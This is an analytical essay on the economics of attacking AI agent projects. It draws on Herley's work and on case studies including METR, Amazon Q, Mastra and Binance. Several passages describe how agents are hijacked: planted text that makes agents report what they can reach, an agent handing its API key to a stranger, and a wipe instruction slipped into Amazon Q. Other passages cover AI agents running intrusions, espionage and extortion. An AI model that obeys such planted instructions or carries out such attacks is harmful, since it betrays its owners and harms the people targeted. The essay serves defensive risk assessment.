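An attacker's profit margins can be very thin. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* cites a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, or $0.000008 per email. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have cost the spammers more than they took in.

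### What tailoring has to make up for

Suppose a mass attacker and a targeted attacker have the same budget. Each one's income is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people he attacks, Y (the yield) is the share of them on whom the attack works, and V is the average amount he gets from each success. With *n* for the targeted ("non-scalable") attack and *s* for the scalable one, the targeted attacker does at least as well only if:

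Nₙ × Yₙ × Vₙ ≥ Nₛ × Yₛ × Vₛ

If the spam campaign just broke even, its budget was $2,800. At the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that pays for about 386 hours of work. A targeted attacker who spends an hour on each victim reaches 386 people, while the spammer reaches 350 million, about 900,000 times as many. To make up the difference, the targeted attacker needs a higher yield, more money per victim, or both.

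Tailoring an attack to its target raises the success rate. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. Even with that advantage, a targeted attacker would need about 200,000 times as much money from each victim as an attacker who sends generic emails.

This calculation understates the targeted attacker's prospects, though, because real spam has a yield far below 16%. Herley's figure for drug-selling spam is about one sale per 12 million emails, so 350 million emails would produce 28 sales at roughly $100 each. Someone who spent an hour on each of 386 people could match that income by selling to 28 of them, or 7%. Herley accepts that a skilled attacker might make up the difference through higher yield alone when mass attacks hardly ever work, but he thinks it would be difficult.

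Targeted attacks may be even harder to make profitable against AI agents. In the ETH Zurich tests on GPT-5, an injection written for any task succeeded about as often as one written for the user's exact request. If that also holds outside the lab, a targeted attacker can't expect a much higher success rate and has to choose more valuable victims.

Competition points him the same way. When many criminals can steal the same thing automatically, the supply grows and the price falls, but an hour of work per victim costs as much as before. Herley therefore expects targeted attackers to stay away from goods that mass attackers already collect. API keys for popular AI services seem to be goods of this kind. (The hour itself may be out of date, since *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a tailored email at $0.002 to $0.004.)

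### Concentrated and visible value

Attackers benefit from targeting richer victims only if value is concentrated in some victims and attackers can tell which ones. If all victims were worth the same amount, none would justify extra effort. Attackers who can't tell rich victims from poor ones will do no better on average than if they chose at random.

Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone. In a talk reported by Threatpost, he said that most users never see most attacks.

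Some agent projects are probably worth much more to an attacker than the rest. A few agents can publish software to millions of people or move large sums, while most can reach only one person's mail and files. How easily outsiders can tell them apart varies widely and depends partly on what the owners publish.

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley calls a target *viable* only if the attack works and the attacker can get something out of it. He points out that everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, but attacking them isn't a reliable way to make money. Similarly, a bank's agent that can't make payments or send data outside the bank may be less attractive than a small shop's agent that can issue refunds.

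Herley thought turning access into money was usually the hardest part of an attack. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs accomplices to pass the money on before the bank notices. Herley considered most other passwords nearly worthless.

This part of his argument is now dated, because attackers can resell AI access directly, without a bank transfer from the victim. Extortion has also become a large business, whereas Herley mentioned ransomware only as one possible strategy. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with known motives to extortion or ransomware, and 4% to espionage alone.

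Data can now be worth stealing even if it matters only to its owner, because an extortionist can demand payment from the victim instead of finding a buyer. The developer's client contract is worthless to most strangers, but she might pay to keep it private. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, but the median payment among those who did was $139,875.

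### Why good targets are hard to find

Suppose that one project in 10,000 is worth a targeted attack, and that an attacker needs one in 20 of the projects he attacks to be worth it. Choosing at random would give him only one in 10,000, so he needs to improve his odds 500-fold. To do that, he has to find signs that are about 500 times more common among good targets than among other projects.

Among a million projects, 100 would be worth attacking. If a sign appeared on half of those and on only one in a thousand of the others, an attacker who chose projects by that sign would find 50 good targets mixed in with about 1,000 bad ones, which is close to the one in 20 he needs. He would miss the other 50 good targets.

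Few real-world tests come close to this accuracy. Herley compares them with mammograms, which are about 14 times as likely to be positive for a woman with cancer as for one without. Doctors needed decades of research and millions of known cases to reach that level. An attacker has to attack people to learn which signs identify good targets, and he loses money on each wrong guess. The rarer good targets are, the stricter he has to be, so he misses more of the few that exist. Herley calculates that making good targets ten times rarer can cut the number an attacker finds by a factor of a thousand.

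Some scammers get victims to identify themselves. An email about a fortune in Nigeria looks ridiculous to most people, and Herley argues that this helps the sender. Sending the email takes almost no effort, but every reply leads to a long correspondence. The ridiculous story puts off everyone except the most trusting recipients, so the scammer doesn't waste that work on people who would never pay.

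An agent could do this sorting for an attacker. The attacker could send the same planted text to thousands of agents, asking each to report which accounts and files it can reach, and then target only the owners with the most to lose. AgentForger showed that a hijacked agent can map an organisation in this way. If this became common, an owner could no longer rely on looking unimportant to outsiders, because the attacker would know what the owner's agent can reach.

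The same economics explain why many careless habits go unexploited for years. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Herley, distinguishes an attacker set on one victim, who can keep trying until he finds her weakest point, from a mass attacker, whose income depends on how well the whole population protects itself. The mass attacker therefore uses only methods that are profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it brought in.

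The developer may have weaknesses, such as an assistant that would send a contract to anyone who gave the file's exact name. A mass attacker won't look up her file names, but a former colleague may already know them.

### Evidence from email and malware

Herley's argument implies that mass attacks should go to people who are easy to reach, whether or not they are rich. Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020), in *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, examined 1.2 billion malicious emails sent to Gmail users over five months. The odds of receiving one were more than five times higher for people whose address and other details had appeared in a data breach. The simplest explanation is that criminals write to the addresses they have, though part of the difference may reflect heavier internet use, which could lead to both more breaches and more spam.

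Wealth seems to matter much less. *Comparing Victims of Phishing and Malware Attacks* (2015), a survey of victims, found that neither income nor savings predicted who fell for phishing. People with lower incomes were slightly more at risk from malware, though the researchers could not explain why. The survey counted successful attacks, so it is weaker evidence about whom criminals target.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) predicted in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers would stick with an old method as long as it kept working, because turning a software flaw into a working attack takes a lot of effort up front. Data on two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec supported this. Mass attackers preferred flaws that were easy to exploit, were slow to take up new ones, and rarely exploited a second flaw in the same version of a program. Earlier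 research had found attackers using only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws.

A popular agent harness probably attracts more mass attacks than an obscure one, even if both are equally secure, because an attacker who develops a method that works on the popular harness can reuse it on every installation.

### Being easy to find and looking valuable

A project's visibility has two parts. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can find the project and get text or requests to its agent. *Visible value* is how clearly the attacker can tell beforehand that an attack would be worth the effort. The table lists likely signs of each.

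| Easy to find | Looks valuable |
|---|---|
| A server that answers anyone on the internet | Many users, or many other programs that depend on the code |
| A public repository containing an agent's settings | Named clients in fields such as law, health or finance |
| A support chat or issue tracker that the agent reads | Posts or job adverts describing what the agent can access |
| An email address on a website or in an old data breach | News of a large investment |
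| A popular harness with its default settings | A cryptocurrency wallet whose balance anyone can look up |

Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis put decoy servers online, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The servers were easy to find but had no visible value. The cloud decoys received about 223,000 requests and the university ones about 68,000, although both sites ran the same pair of programs. A few very active senders inflated these totals, and counting separate internet addresses reduces the gap to less than two to one. Still, a server's location alone seems to affect how much attention it gets. Fewer than half of the addresses requested the server's front page, and Elzer and colleagues suggest that some attackers may have picked their targets beforehand from a search engine for internet-connected machines.

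A popular agent can become easy to find without its owners intending it. OpenClaw's makers designed it to run on the owner's own device, but *ASTELD* (2026) reports that about 500,000 installations were reachable from the internet in late March 2026, and that known flaws would have let an attacker run commands on more than 15,000 of them.

An attacker who finds a project on a badly exposed server can also see how valuable it is. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that scans found more than 900 OpenClaw installations that required no login and were leaking API keys, access tokens and conversation histories. Criminals also adapted password-stealing malware to look where OpenClaw keeps its credentials, which took little effort because those places are the same on most machines.

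### Visibility and sensitivity together

The next table shows the attacks expected for each combination of visibility and sensitivity, based on Herley's argument. Sensitivity here means the harm or gain that would follow from misuse of a project's data, credentials or powers.

| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low visibility** | Automated scans and mass-mailed injections, with little to lose. *Example: a hobbyist's agent that sorts recipes* | Mostly the same crude attacks, but one success could be disastrous. Tailored attacks come mainly from people who already know the project. *Example: a small law firm's unadvertised mail agent* |
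| **High visibility** | More automated attacks, along with pranksters, researchers and people testing their skills. *Example: Fiu, the agent in the hackmyclaw challenge* | All of these, plus patient attackers who study the project and its staff. *Example: an agent that can publish updates to a widely used program* |

The developer's assistant belongs in the top row because hardly anyone has heard of her application. Its sensitivity depends on what she has connected. She has little to lose if the assistant has only the translation key, with a spending limit on it, and much more if it has access to client contracts and can publish releases, though strangers have no way of knowing that.

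Risk is easiest to misjudge when a project is highly sensitive but not very visible. The law firm's agent may face only clumsy attacks for years, and its owners may wrongly conclude that it would also withstand a tailored one.

The table also doesn't show when a project is high on one part of visibility but low on the other. A hospital might leave an agent's server open to the internet under a meaningless address. Nobody would pick it out as a valuable target, but an automated scan would find it within days or weeks, and whoever ran the scan could then look inside. For such a project, discoverability is the more urgent problem. For a famous company whose agent has no public address or inbox, the more urgent problem is that attackers know it is worth the effort and will look for an indirect way in.

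### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits his model to attackers who want money and leaves open which targets are most at risk from attackers with other motives. A spy agency may spend far more on a document than anyone would pay for it. Its staff is still limited, so it also has to choose targets, but it chooses them by what it wants to know.

Motives vary between industries. In Verizon's data, espionage was a motive in 3% of breaches in finance, 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education. A university laboratory with little money may therefore face attackers who are more patient than its budget would suggest. The true figures may be higher, because these are shares of known breaches and good spies are less likely to get caught.

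Rivals, former employees and abusive partners already have a victim in mind and know what she has, so they don't need the 500-fold improvement in odds that a criminal searching for a target does. Most projects will never face such an attacker, but looking unimportant to strangers doesn't protect the ones that do.

Activists and pranksters often want attention, so a project's fame may be enough to attract them. Herley describes attackers who spent several hours getting into the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping several of his devices. Honan suffered no direct financial loss, and Herley uses the case to show how hard it is to make money from access. A model based on profit also would not predict that attackers would spend hours on one victim without making money.

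### A way to reach somebody else

An attacker may choose a project only to reach its users. The developer's own data might be worth little, but if her application runs on computers at a thousand companies, an altered release could reach all of them. In Verizon's data, 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier, up from about 30% the year before.

A project's value to an attacker can be hard to estimate because its owner may not know who depends on it. A small code library can become part of a major product without its author hearing about it. An attacker who had listed the product's components would see the library as a poorly guarded way in, even if its author still thought of it as obscure. To judge how attractive a project is, its owner therefore has to consider what its users could lose as well as what she could lose.

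### Can an owner rely on obscurity?

Security designers have traditionally told people not to try to predict an attacker's choices. Allodi and colleagues trace the usual assumption to the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who wanted systems to withstand "arbitrary behavior of the saboteur". The case for this is strong, because an owner can't know who is interested in her or what they have found out. An attacker who finds a weakness in a common product can also share or sell the method, and people with no skill can then use it.

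A project's value can also become known suddenly. A news story, a large new client or a leaked customer list can turn an unknown project into an obvious target, as fame did with Moltbook. In the earlier illustration, an attacker tries one project in a thousand each year and succeeds in half of his attempts, so each project's yearly risk is one in 2,000. If publicity raises a project's chance of being attacked to one in ten, its risk rises to one in 20, even though the software hasn't changed. The owner may also have no time to react, because old posts and public repositories already describe how her agent works.

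Herley replies that the assumption can't be true of everyone at once. Two billion users would outnumber even two million attackers a thousand to one, so most people could not have a determined attacker of their own. He also objects that the assumption makes sensible choices impossible. If an owner had to block every possible attack, blocking half would be as useless as blocking none, yet most people take only partial precautions and come to no harm.

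Both positions are reasonable, because the right way to test a defence is against a fully informed attacker, while Herley's argument is about how often an owner will face one. The makers of a model or a popular harness should assume such an attacker, since somebody will certainly study a product with hundreds of thousands of installations. The developer can reasonably assume that no stranger has researched her clients and file names. That lowers the number of attempts she can expect, but not the damage a successful one would do.

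Some kinds of obscurity protect against mass attacks. If the developer keeps her credentials outside the harness's usual folder, malware that checks only that folder will miss them, and its author won't write a special version for her. But an attacker who has singled her out will look elsewhere. Herley also suggests creating *phantom targets*, such as fake bank accounts, which waste an attacker's effort and make real targets harder to pick out.

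His advice on which attacks to ignore needs more care. He proposes ranking them by probable harm to the whole population, which makes sense for an email provider protecting millions of people, because a rare attack that ruins one customer in a million adds little to the total harm. But an owner has only her own project, and if an attack ruins it, her loss is no smaller because other projects were spared.

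## How have attacks differed between projects?

If Herley is right, crude automated attacks should reach almost any project, while slow, tailored attacks should go mainly to projects that look worth the trouble. The best test would use a random sample of projects with a record of every attack on each. No such sample exists, but a few victims have described attacks in enough detail to compare how the attackers found their targets, how hard they worked and what they got.

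### A stolen key at METR

METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sometimes before their release. In an August security update, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. They are useful to compare because METR's staff, funding and reputation were roughly the same in both.

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and managing them through a web dashboard. The researcher wanted to reach the dashboard from anywhere, but only after logging in with a Google account. An AI had written the dashboard's code, which had a *fail-open* flaw, meaning that it let everyone in when the login check malfunctioned. The dashboard was open to the whole internet for several days.

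METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard through certificate transparency lists, which are public records of the security certificates that websites receive. New sites appear in these lists quickly, so a program can watch for names that suggest language models or agents. The attacker then asked an agent on the dashboard for its API key and got it. He also added his own login key to the server so that he could return.

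Over the next three weeks he used the API key to consume credits worth about $600,000. METR lost no cash because the model's developer had provided the credits for free, but this also meant there was no bill to check, which made the theft harder to notice. METR could not set a spending limit on the key, and its staff were used to heavy traffic and frequent error messages from their own large evaluations.

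The thief probably earned far less than $600,000, because stolen AI access sells cheaply. Still, the attack seems to have taken him very little work.

### The campaign against METR in May

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the most capable AI models. They used AI agents heavily to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They also tried passwords stolen from other sites, attempted to obtain access tokens, scanned new services METR put online, and sent phishing messages to staff.

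METR's public website for viewing *transcripts*, the records of what AI agents did during tests, also accepted database queries. A bug let those queries reach unpublished data, and the database accidentally included some output from sensitive models. The attackers probed this feature in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent security researcher found it and reported it to METR, which paid a bounty.

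METR came closer to a serious leak than the outcome suggests. After the tip, it shut down nearly all its public services, including the faulty one. A few days later, it put that service back online without having noticed the bug, but the attackers didn't return to it.

METR sorts its data and credentials into four classes and keeps the two most sensitive behind internal barriers. The table shows how far each incident got.

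| Class | What it contains | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Transcripts and results that METR has released | Already public | Already public |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results about public models; API keys for those models | The attacker stole and used one key | The bug exposed unpublished results, but METR found no sign that the attackers read them |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Output from private models or models' hidden reasoning; keys for private models or models without safeguards | Not reached; the researcher had no access to this class | The bug exposed some output, but METR believes the attackers did not access it |
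| 4. Highly sensitive information | AI companies' model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents | Not reached, for the same reason | Not reached |

These classes mostly rank how secret something is. The stolen key was in the second-lowest class because it gave access only to models the public can already use, yet someone holding it could spend $600,000. An owner who sorts credentials by what they reveal can easily overlook how much someone could spend with them.

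The March thief could have used any working key, so he did not need to know that he had found METR. The May group chose METR and tried many more methods, but as far as METR can tell, it got nothing. The results differed because of the defences each attack met. The March server was outside METR's normal controls and had no working login, whereas the May attackers would have had to find an obscure bug and then pick out the sensitive transcripts. An attack's success is therefore a poor guide to the effort behind it.

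### A malicious instruction in Amazon Q

Attackers can also compromise a project to reach its users. In *Coding Agent Security*, kenhuangus describes such an attack on Amazon Q, a coding agent that developers can install in the VS Code editor. Amazon publishes some of the agent's code, and anyone may propose changes.

In July 2025 an attacker proposed a change to the code of an Amazon extension and, through a lapse in Amazon's review, gained permission to alter the code directly. He inserted an instruction for the extension's agent to return the user's computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped this instruction in version 1.84.0. The extension had about 964,000 installations, though not all of them would have updated to that version. Amazon revoked the credentials involved and removed the instruction in the next release.

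Amazon said the commands contained errors that stopped them from running in normal conditions. Some researchers replied that part of the code did run but did no damage.

By targeting one project, the attacker mounted a mass attack on everyone who used it. He had to get past Amazon's review only once, and reaching each additional user cost him nothing. Even if he had spent $10,000 on the work, it would have cost him about one cent per installation.

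But wiping computers brings in no money, so a profit-based model does not explain this attack. It better fits a similar attack in June 2026, when attackers used one stolen developer account to republish more than 140 software packages belonging to Mastra, a popular framework for building agents. The altered packages pulled in a component that stole cryptocurrency wallets from people who installed them.

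Attacks on shared software are common. Phoenix Security, cited by kenhuangus, counted 37 campaigns to spread malicious packages in the first half of 2026, 2.6 times as many as in all of 2025. At least 14 of the 59 campaigns it has tracked used methods aimed at coding agents, such as hiding instructions in the files where an agent looks for a project's rules.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had been preparing the theft since at least June.

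That month, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software, while trying to install an AI coding tool. The attackers had advertised the tampered copy so that it appeared above the real one in search results, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work he did and who his colleagues were.

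In September, someone posing as a recruiter contacted another Binance engineer through a real job site. The engineer had two interviews and met the supposed chief executive of a fake company. The attackers then assigned a programming exercise, which the engineer downloaded to a work computer. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that the exercise contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.

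On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' machines. One of the two was the engineer they had tricked in June. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), they found permission on one of the machines to deploy *containers*, packaged programs that run on the company's servers. Nine days later, they used this permission and stolen credentials to deploy a container with a script that authorised withdrawals.

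The script moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. Binance received an alert and began freezing assets, but the thieves kept withdrawing other currencies for nearly four hours. Binance had to devise procedures for cancelling the authorisations the thieves had created. It eventually froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and promised to cover its customers' losses.

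Binance found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). The thieves apparently didn't need the keys, because they could make Binance's own systems approve the transfers.

Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. He said the attackers didn't need a language model for anything else, including the tampered installer, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to deploy programs. Security experts have warned about fake job interviews for years. Segal added that employees may be slow to report malware if doing so means admitting they were job hunting on a work computer.

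It is unclear exactly how the attackers used the AI tool. ITPro refers to a flaw in it, while Binance's statement mentions "compromised internal AI tooling", which could also mean that the attackers used the tool through the engineer's account. The difference matters to other companies because a flaw can be patched, but if the tool would have given any logged-in employee control of colleagues' machines, the problem was how much access it had.

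Binance also said that it had blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each counts as one attempt, a single success in 58 is a rate of 1.7%. That rate would be respectable in many injection tests, but here one success was enough because billions of dollars were within reach.

The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies involvement. The FBI's notice did not establish how the thieves got in, so the details of the break-in come mainly from Binance, whose investigation was still preliminary.

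### RAND's five levels of attacker

The research organisation RAND has a scale for comparing attacks like these by the people, time and money behind them. RAND (2024) developed it for a report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale for protecting research ideas.

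| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random |
| 2. Professional opportunist | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups and industrial spies; also disgruntled employees, who have less money but more access |
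| 4. Leading state institution | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5. Top-priority state operation | 1,000 leading experts | Years | Up to $1 billion | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. The scale ranks operations, so the same group can appear at different levels. A skilled hacker is at level 1 while scanning the internet at random.

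The March theft from METR fits level 1, since it required only a scan and a question. An amateur (level 1) or an individual professional (level 2) could have made the change to Amazon Q. Mastra's attackers had to obtain a developer's account and prepare malware, which suggests level 2. The May campaign against METR was sustained and used many methods, so it probably belongs at level 2 or 3, depending on how many people were involved.

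The Binance attackers operated at level 3 or above. Ten skilled people could plausibly have carried out the known steps in five months. If the FBI is right, a state also backed them, which suggests level 4. The attack was worthwhile with or without state backing. Even if it cost $10 million, the roughly $3.4 billion that Binance did not freeze would be more than 300 times as much, before any laundering losses.

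These placements are rough, because nobody has published the attackers' budgets and their methods don't show what else they were capable of. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which kinds of attack attackers at each level could carry out. The experts thought even amateurs could use social engineering or exploit exposed credentials, faulty settings and weaknesses in the software supply chain, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. A state agency has no reason to use an expensive method when a simpler one, such as a fake job interview, would work. The levels above are therefore best read as the least an attacker would have needed.

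### Do the cases fit the pattern?

Attacks have differed in how closely they were tailored to the project. In March METR lost a key that any thief could have used, as did a small Mexican company whose Gemini bill reached $82,314. Binance was famous and visibly held billions, and its attackers spent months learning about individual employees. Fiu, the agent in the hackmyclaw challenge, was well known but had little worth stealing, and it attracted thousands of mostly casual attempts.

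Amazon Q fits the prediction less well. It was prominent, and control over it could have harmed a very large number of people, but the known attack was simple and made no money. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because prominent projects should attract crude attackers as well as patient ones. But their owners can't concentrate only on spies and organised criminals, because a change proposed by a stranger may be enough to cause a disaster.

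The May campaign against METR falls between the scalable and targeted attacks that Herley describes. The attackers chose METR specifically but left much of the search for weaknesses to AI agents, so the campaign may have needed less human work than Herley assumed for a targeted attack.

None of these cases involves a highly sensitive but almost unknown project, such as a small law firm's mail agent. This gap matters because it is hard to tell whether such projects are rarely attacked or their operators just rarely write about attacks.

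The cases are weak evidence for the pattern because fame affects which attacks the public hears about. Even if patient attackers targeted obscure and famous projects equally often, journalists would still write mostly about the famous ones, and the published cases would look much as they do now. A long, tailored campaign against an unknown project with little to steal would count against Herley's argument, but the victim might never discover it or might have no reason to publish the details.

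Crude attacks are also easy to miss. METR has a security programme and still failed to notice the theft for weeks, so a thief who spent $50 a week on somebody's key might go undetected for years. The most advanced attacks can stay secret even after they are discovered, and many national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Binance's loss was hard to hide because anyone can follow transfers on a public blockchain, whereas a spy who copied the company's email would leave no such trail. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that two analysis firms linked the theft to North Korea within a day.

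Victims also choose what to disclose. METR showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording. Binance called the attack on it "sophisticated". The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* points out that companies and journalists use this word very freely, and it can make a company look less careless for having been attacked. But both organisations also admitted embarrassing mistakes, which makes their accounts more credible.

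Lists of AI security incidents can also give a misleading picture. A survey by kenhuangus, which was sponsored by a vendor of access controls for agents, describes eight incidents. By a rough count, four were demonstrations or discoveries by security researchers, two were accidents in which an agent deleted a company's data, and only the Amazon Q and Mastra cases involved a hostile attacker.

The table compares the main cases. The ratings for visibility, sensitivity and RAND level are judgements based on the published accounts.

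| Case | Visibility | Sensitivity | Attacker's effort | RAND level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican software company, February 2026 | Low | Moderate: a key that could run up large bills | Unknown, probably small | 1 | $82,314 in charges |
| Fiu, February 2026 | High | Low | Mostly one-off emails from volunteers | 1 | No secrets leaked in 6,000 attempts |
| METR, March 2026 | Server easy to find | Low in secrecy, high in spending power | Probably a scan, then a direct request | 1 | Credits worth about $600,000 used |
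| METR, May 2026 | High | High: access to unreleased models | Sustained probing, largely by AI agents, and phishing | 2–3 | No known access to private data |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | High | High: about 964,000 installations | One malicious change | 1–2 | Official release altered, no known damage |
| Mastra, June 2026 | High | High: many developers install its packages | One stolen account and prepared malware | 2 | More than 140 packages altered |
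| Binance, June to October 2026 | High | Very high: direct control of customers' money | Five months of tailored work | 3–4 | About $6.3 billion taken, $2.85 billion of it frozen |

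## Does cheap AI labour make every project worth targeting?

Herley's argument depends on the price of human work. Studying one victim takes a person about an hour, so most victims aren't worth studying. If a language model can do that work for a few cents, many more projects could become profitable targets.

### Breadth and depth

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues predicted this change in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025). Previously, criminals had to choose between attacking many victims and putting a lot of effort into one, much as in Herley's distinction between scalable and targeted attacks. The paper argued that language models could let attackers put a lot of effort into each of many victims.

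Their argument uses a simple equation, in which an *exploit* is a working attack on a software flaw:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Finding a usable flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs somewhat less than finding one in a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers concentrate on popular software. They also tend to do the same thing to every victim, such as encrypting all the files and demanding payment, because working out what each person would pay most to protect used to take too long. An AI model could make flaws cheaper to find, which would put rarely used programs at risk, and could also increase the profit from each victim by tailoring the attack.

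An attacker can tolerate a model's mistakes. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of their income.

### A test on the Enron emails

Carlini and colleagues tested how well language models could find valuable information in half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. A conventional scanner found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, and just under 70% of its findings were correct. Cheap language models found more than 600 for $60 to $100, and over 95% were correct. The researchers calculated that the models were the better choice if each password was worth more than 40 cents to the attacker.

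They also had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe everyone each employee wrote to. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague by combining clues from many emails. No other model they tried could do this reliably. Processing the whole archive this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least about $20 per employee. Someone who hijacked the developer's mail assistant could sort through her correspondence the same way.

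Another experiment looked for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It cost $270 and found three serious flaws, or $90 per flaw. That was too much for a criminal to pay for a flaw affecting so few users, since companies with millions of users were paying only about $500 on average for reports of similar flaws. Carlini and colleagues thought all their attacks were still too expensive to be profitable.

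These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. The password counts may be too high for a modern mailbox, because people now email passwords less often. The costs are probably far too high too. Carlini and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. A further 900-fold fall would cut the cost per mailbox from $20 to about two cents.

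### The targeting condition with cheaper labour

The table reworks Herley's comparison of a spammer and a targeted attacker who each have $2,800 to spend. The first row is the original case, and the second and third cut the cost per victim by factors of 100 and 1,000. All three assume that tailoring makes an attack 4.5 times as likely to work.

| Cost per victim | Victims reached | Money needed per successful attack, compared with the spammer | Share of targets that must be worth attacking |
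|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | 386 | About 200,000 times as much | 1 in 20 |
| 7.25 cents | About 38,600 | About 2,000 times as much | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.725 cents | About 386,000 | About 200 times as much | 1 in 20,000 |

The last column uses the earlier example, in which one project in 10,000 was worth a targeted attack and the attacker had to improve his odds 500-fold. If his costs fall a hundredfold, he needs only a fivefold improvement. If they fall a thousandfold, he can profit from targets chosen at random, so looking unimportant no longer protects anyone he can reach.

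Whether a particular project is worth attacking also depends on the cost of turning access into money. Suppose a tailored attack takes $500 of skilled work and succeeds 1% of the time, and each success requires another $200 of human work to sell what the attacker stole or collect a ransom. If he takes V from an average success, he makes a profit when:

0.01 × (V − $200) > cost per attempt

At $500 per attempt, V has to exceed $50,200. The threshold falls to $700 if an attempt costs $5, and to $250 if it costs 50 cents.

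| Project | Assumed takings per success | $500 per attempt | $5 per attempt | 50 cents per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's recipe agent | $6 | Not profitable | Not profitable | Not profitable |
| Developer's assistant, with a client contract | $465 | Not profitable | Not profitable | Profitable |
| Small law firm's mail agent | $6,200 | Not profitable | Profitable | Profitable |
| Agent that publishes a widely used program | $200,000 | Profitable | Profitable | Profitable |

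The $6 is the median price of a stolen account in the *Q4 2025 Threat Intelligence Report* from Kasada, which sells protection against bots. The takings from the developer and the law firm are based on assumed ransom demands of $1,500 and $20,000, with 31% of victims paying, as in Verizon's ransomware data. The $200,000 is a guess.

The calculation also assumes that every project is equally hard to attack, that AI does the work as well as a person, and that competition between criminals doesn't reduce their takings. It leaves out the risk of arrest. If the cost of an attempt falls a thousandfold, the threshold falls only about 200-fold, because the human work still costs $200. If software did that work too, the threshold at 50 cents per attempt would be $50.

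Some parts of an attack can already cost only a few dollars. Kasada's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that an AI model defeated a commercial software-licensing system in under five hours for $3.88.

### Attacks that AI agents have carried out

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80–90% of the work. The trade publication MSSP Alert reports that a few of the attempts succeeded and that people stepped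 in at four to six decision points in each.

If those percentages reflect the labour saved, the group cut the human work per target by a factor of five to ten, well short of a hundred. It also used the saved labour to target the kinds of organisation that spies have always wanted to get into.

On 10 May 2026 the security company Sysdig observed an AI agent carrying out an intrusion after the initial break-in, deciding what to do as it went. The agent copied an internal database in less than two minutes, and the whole attack took under an hour. It was the first intrusion driven by an AI agent that Sysdig had captured. In late June Sysdig saw an agent run much of an extortion operation, including delivering the ransom note, though CyberScoop reports that the agent didn't accomplish every step. These cases suggest that some of the $200 of human work in the calculation could also become cheaper.

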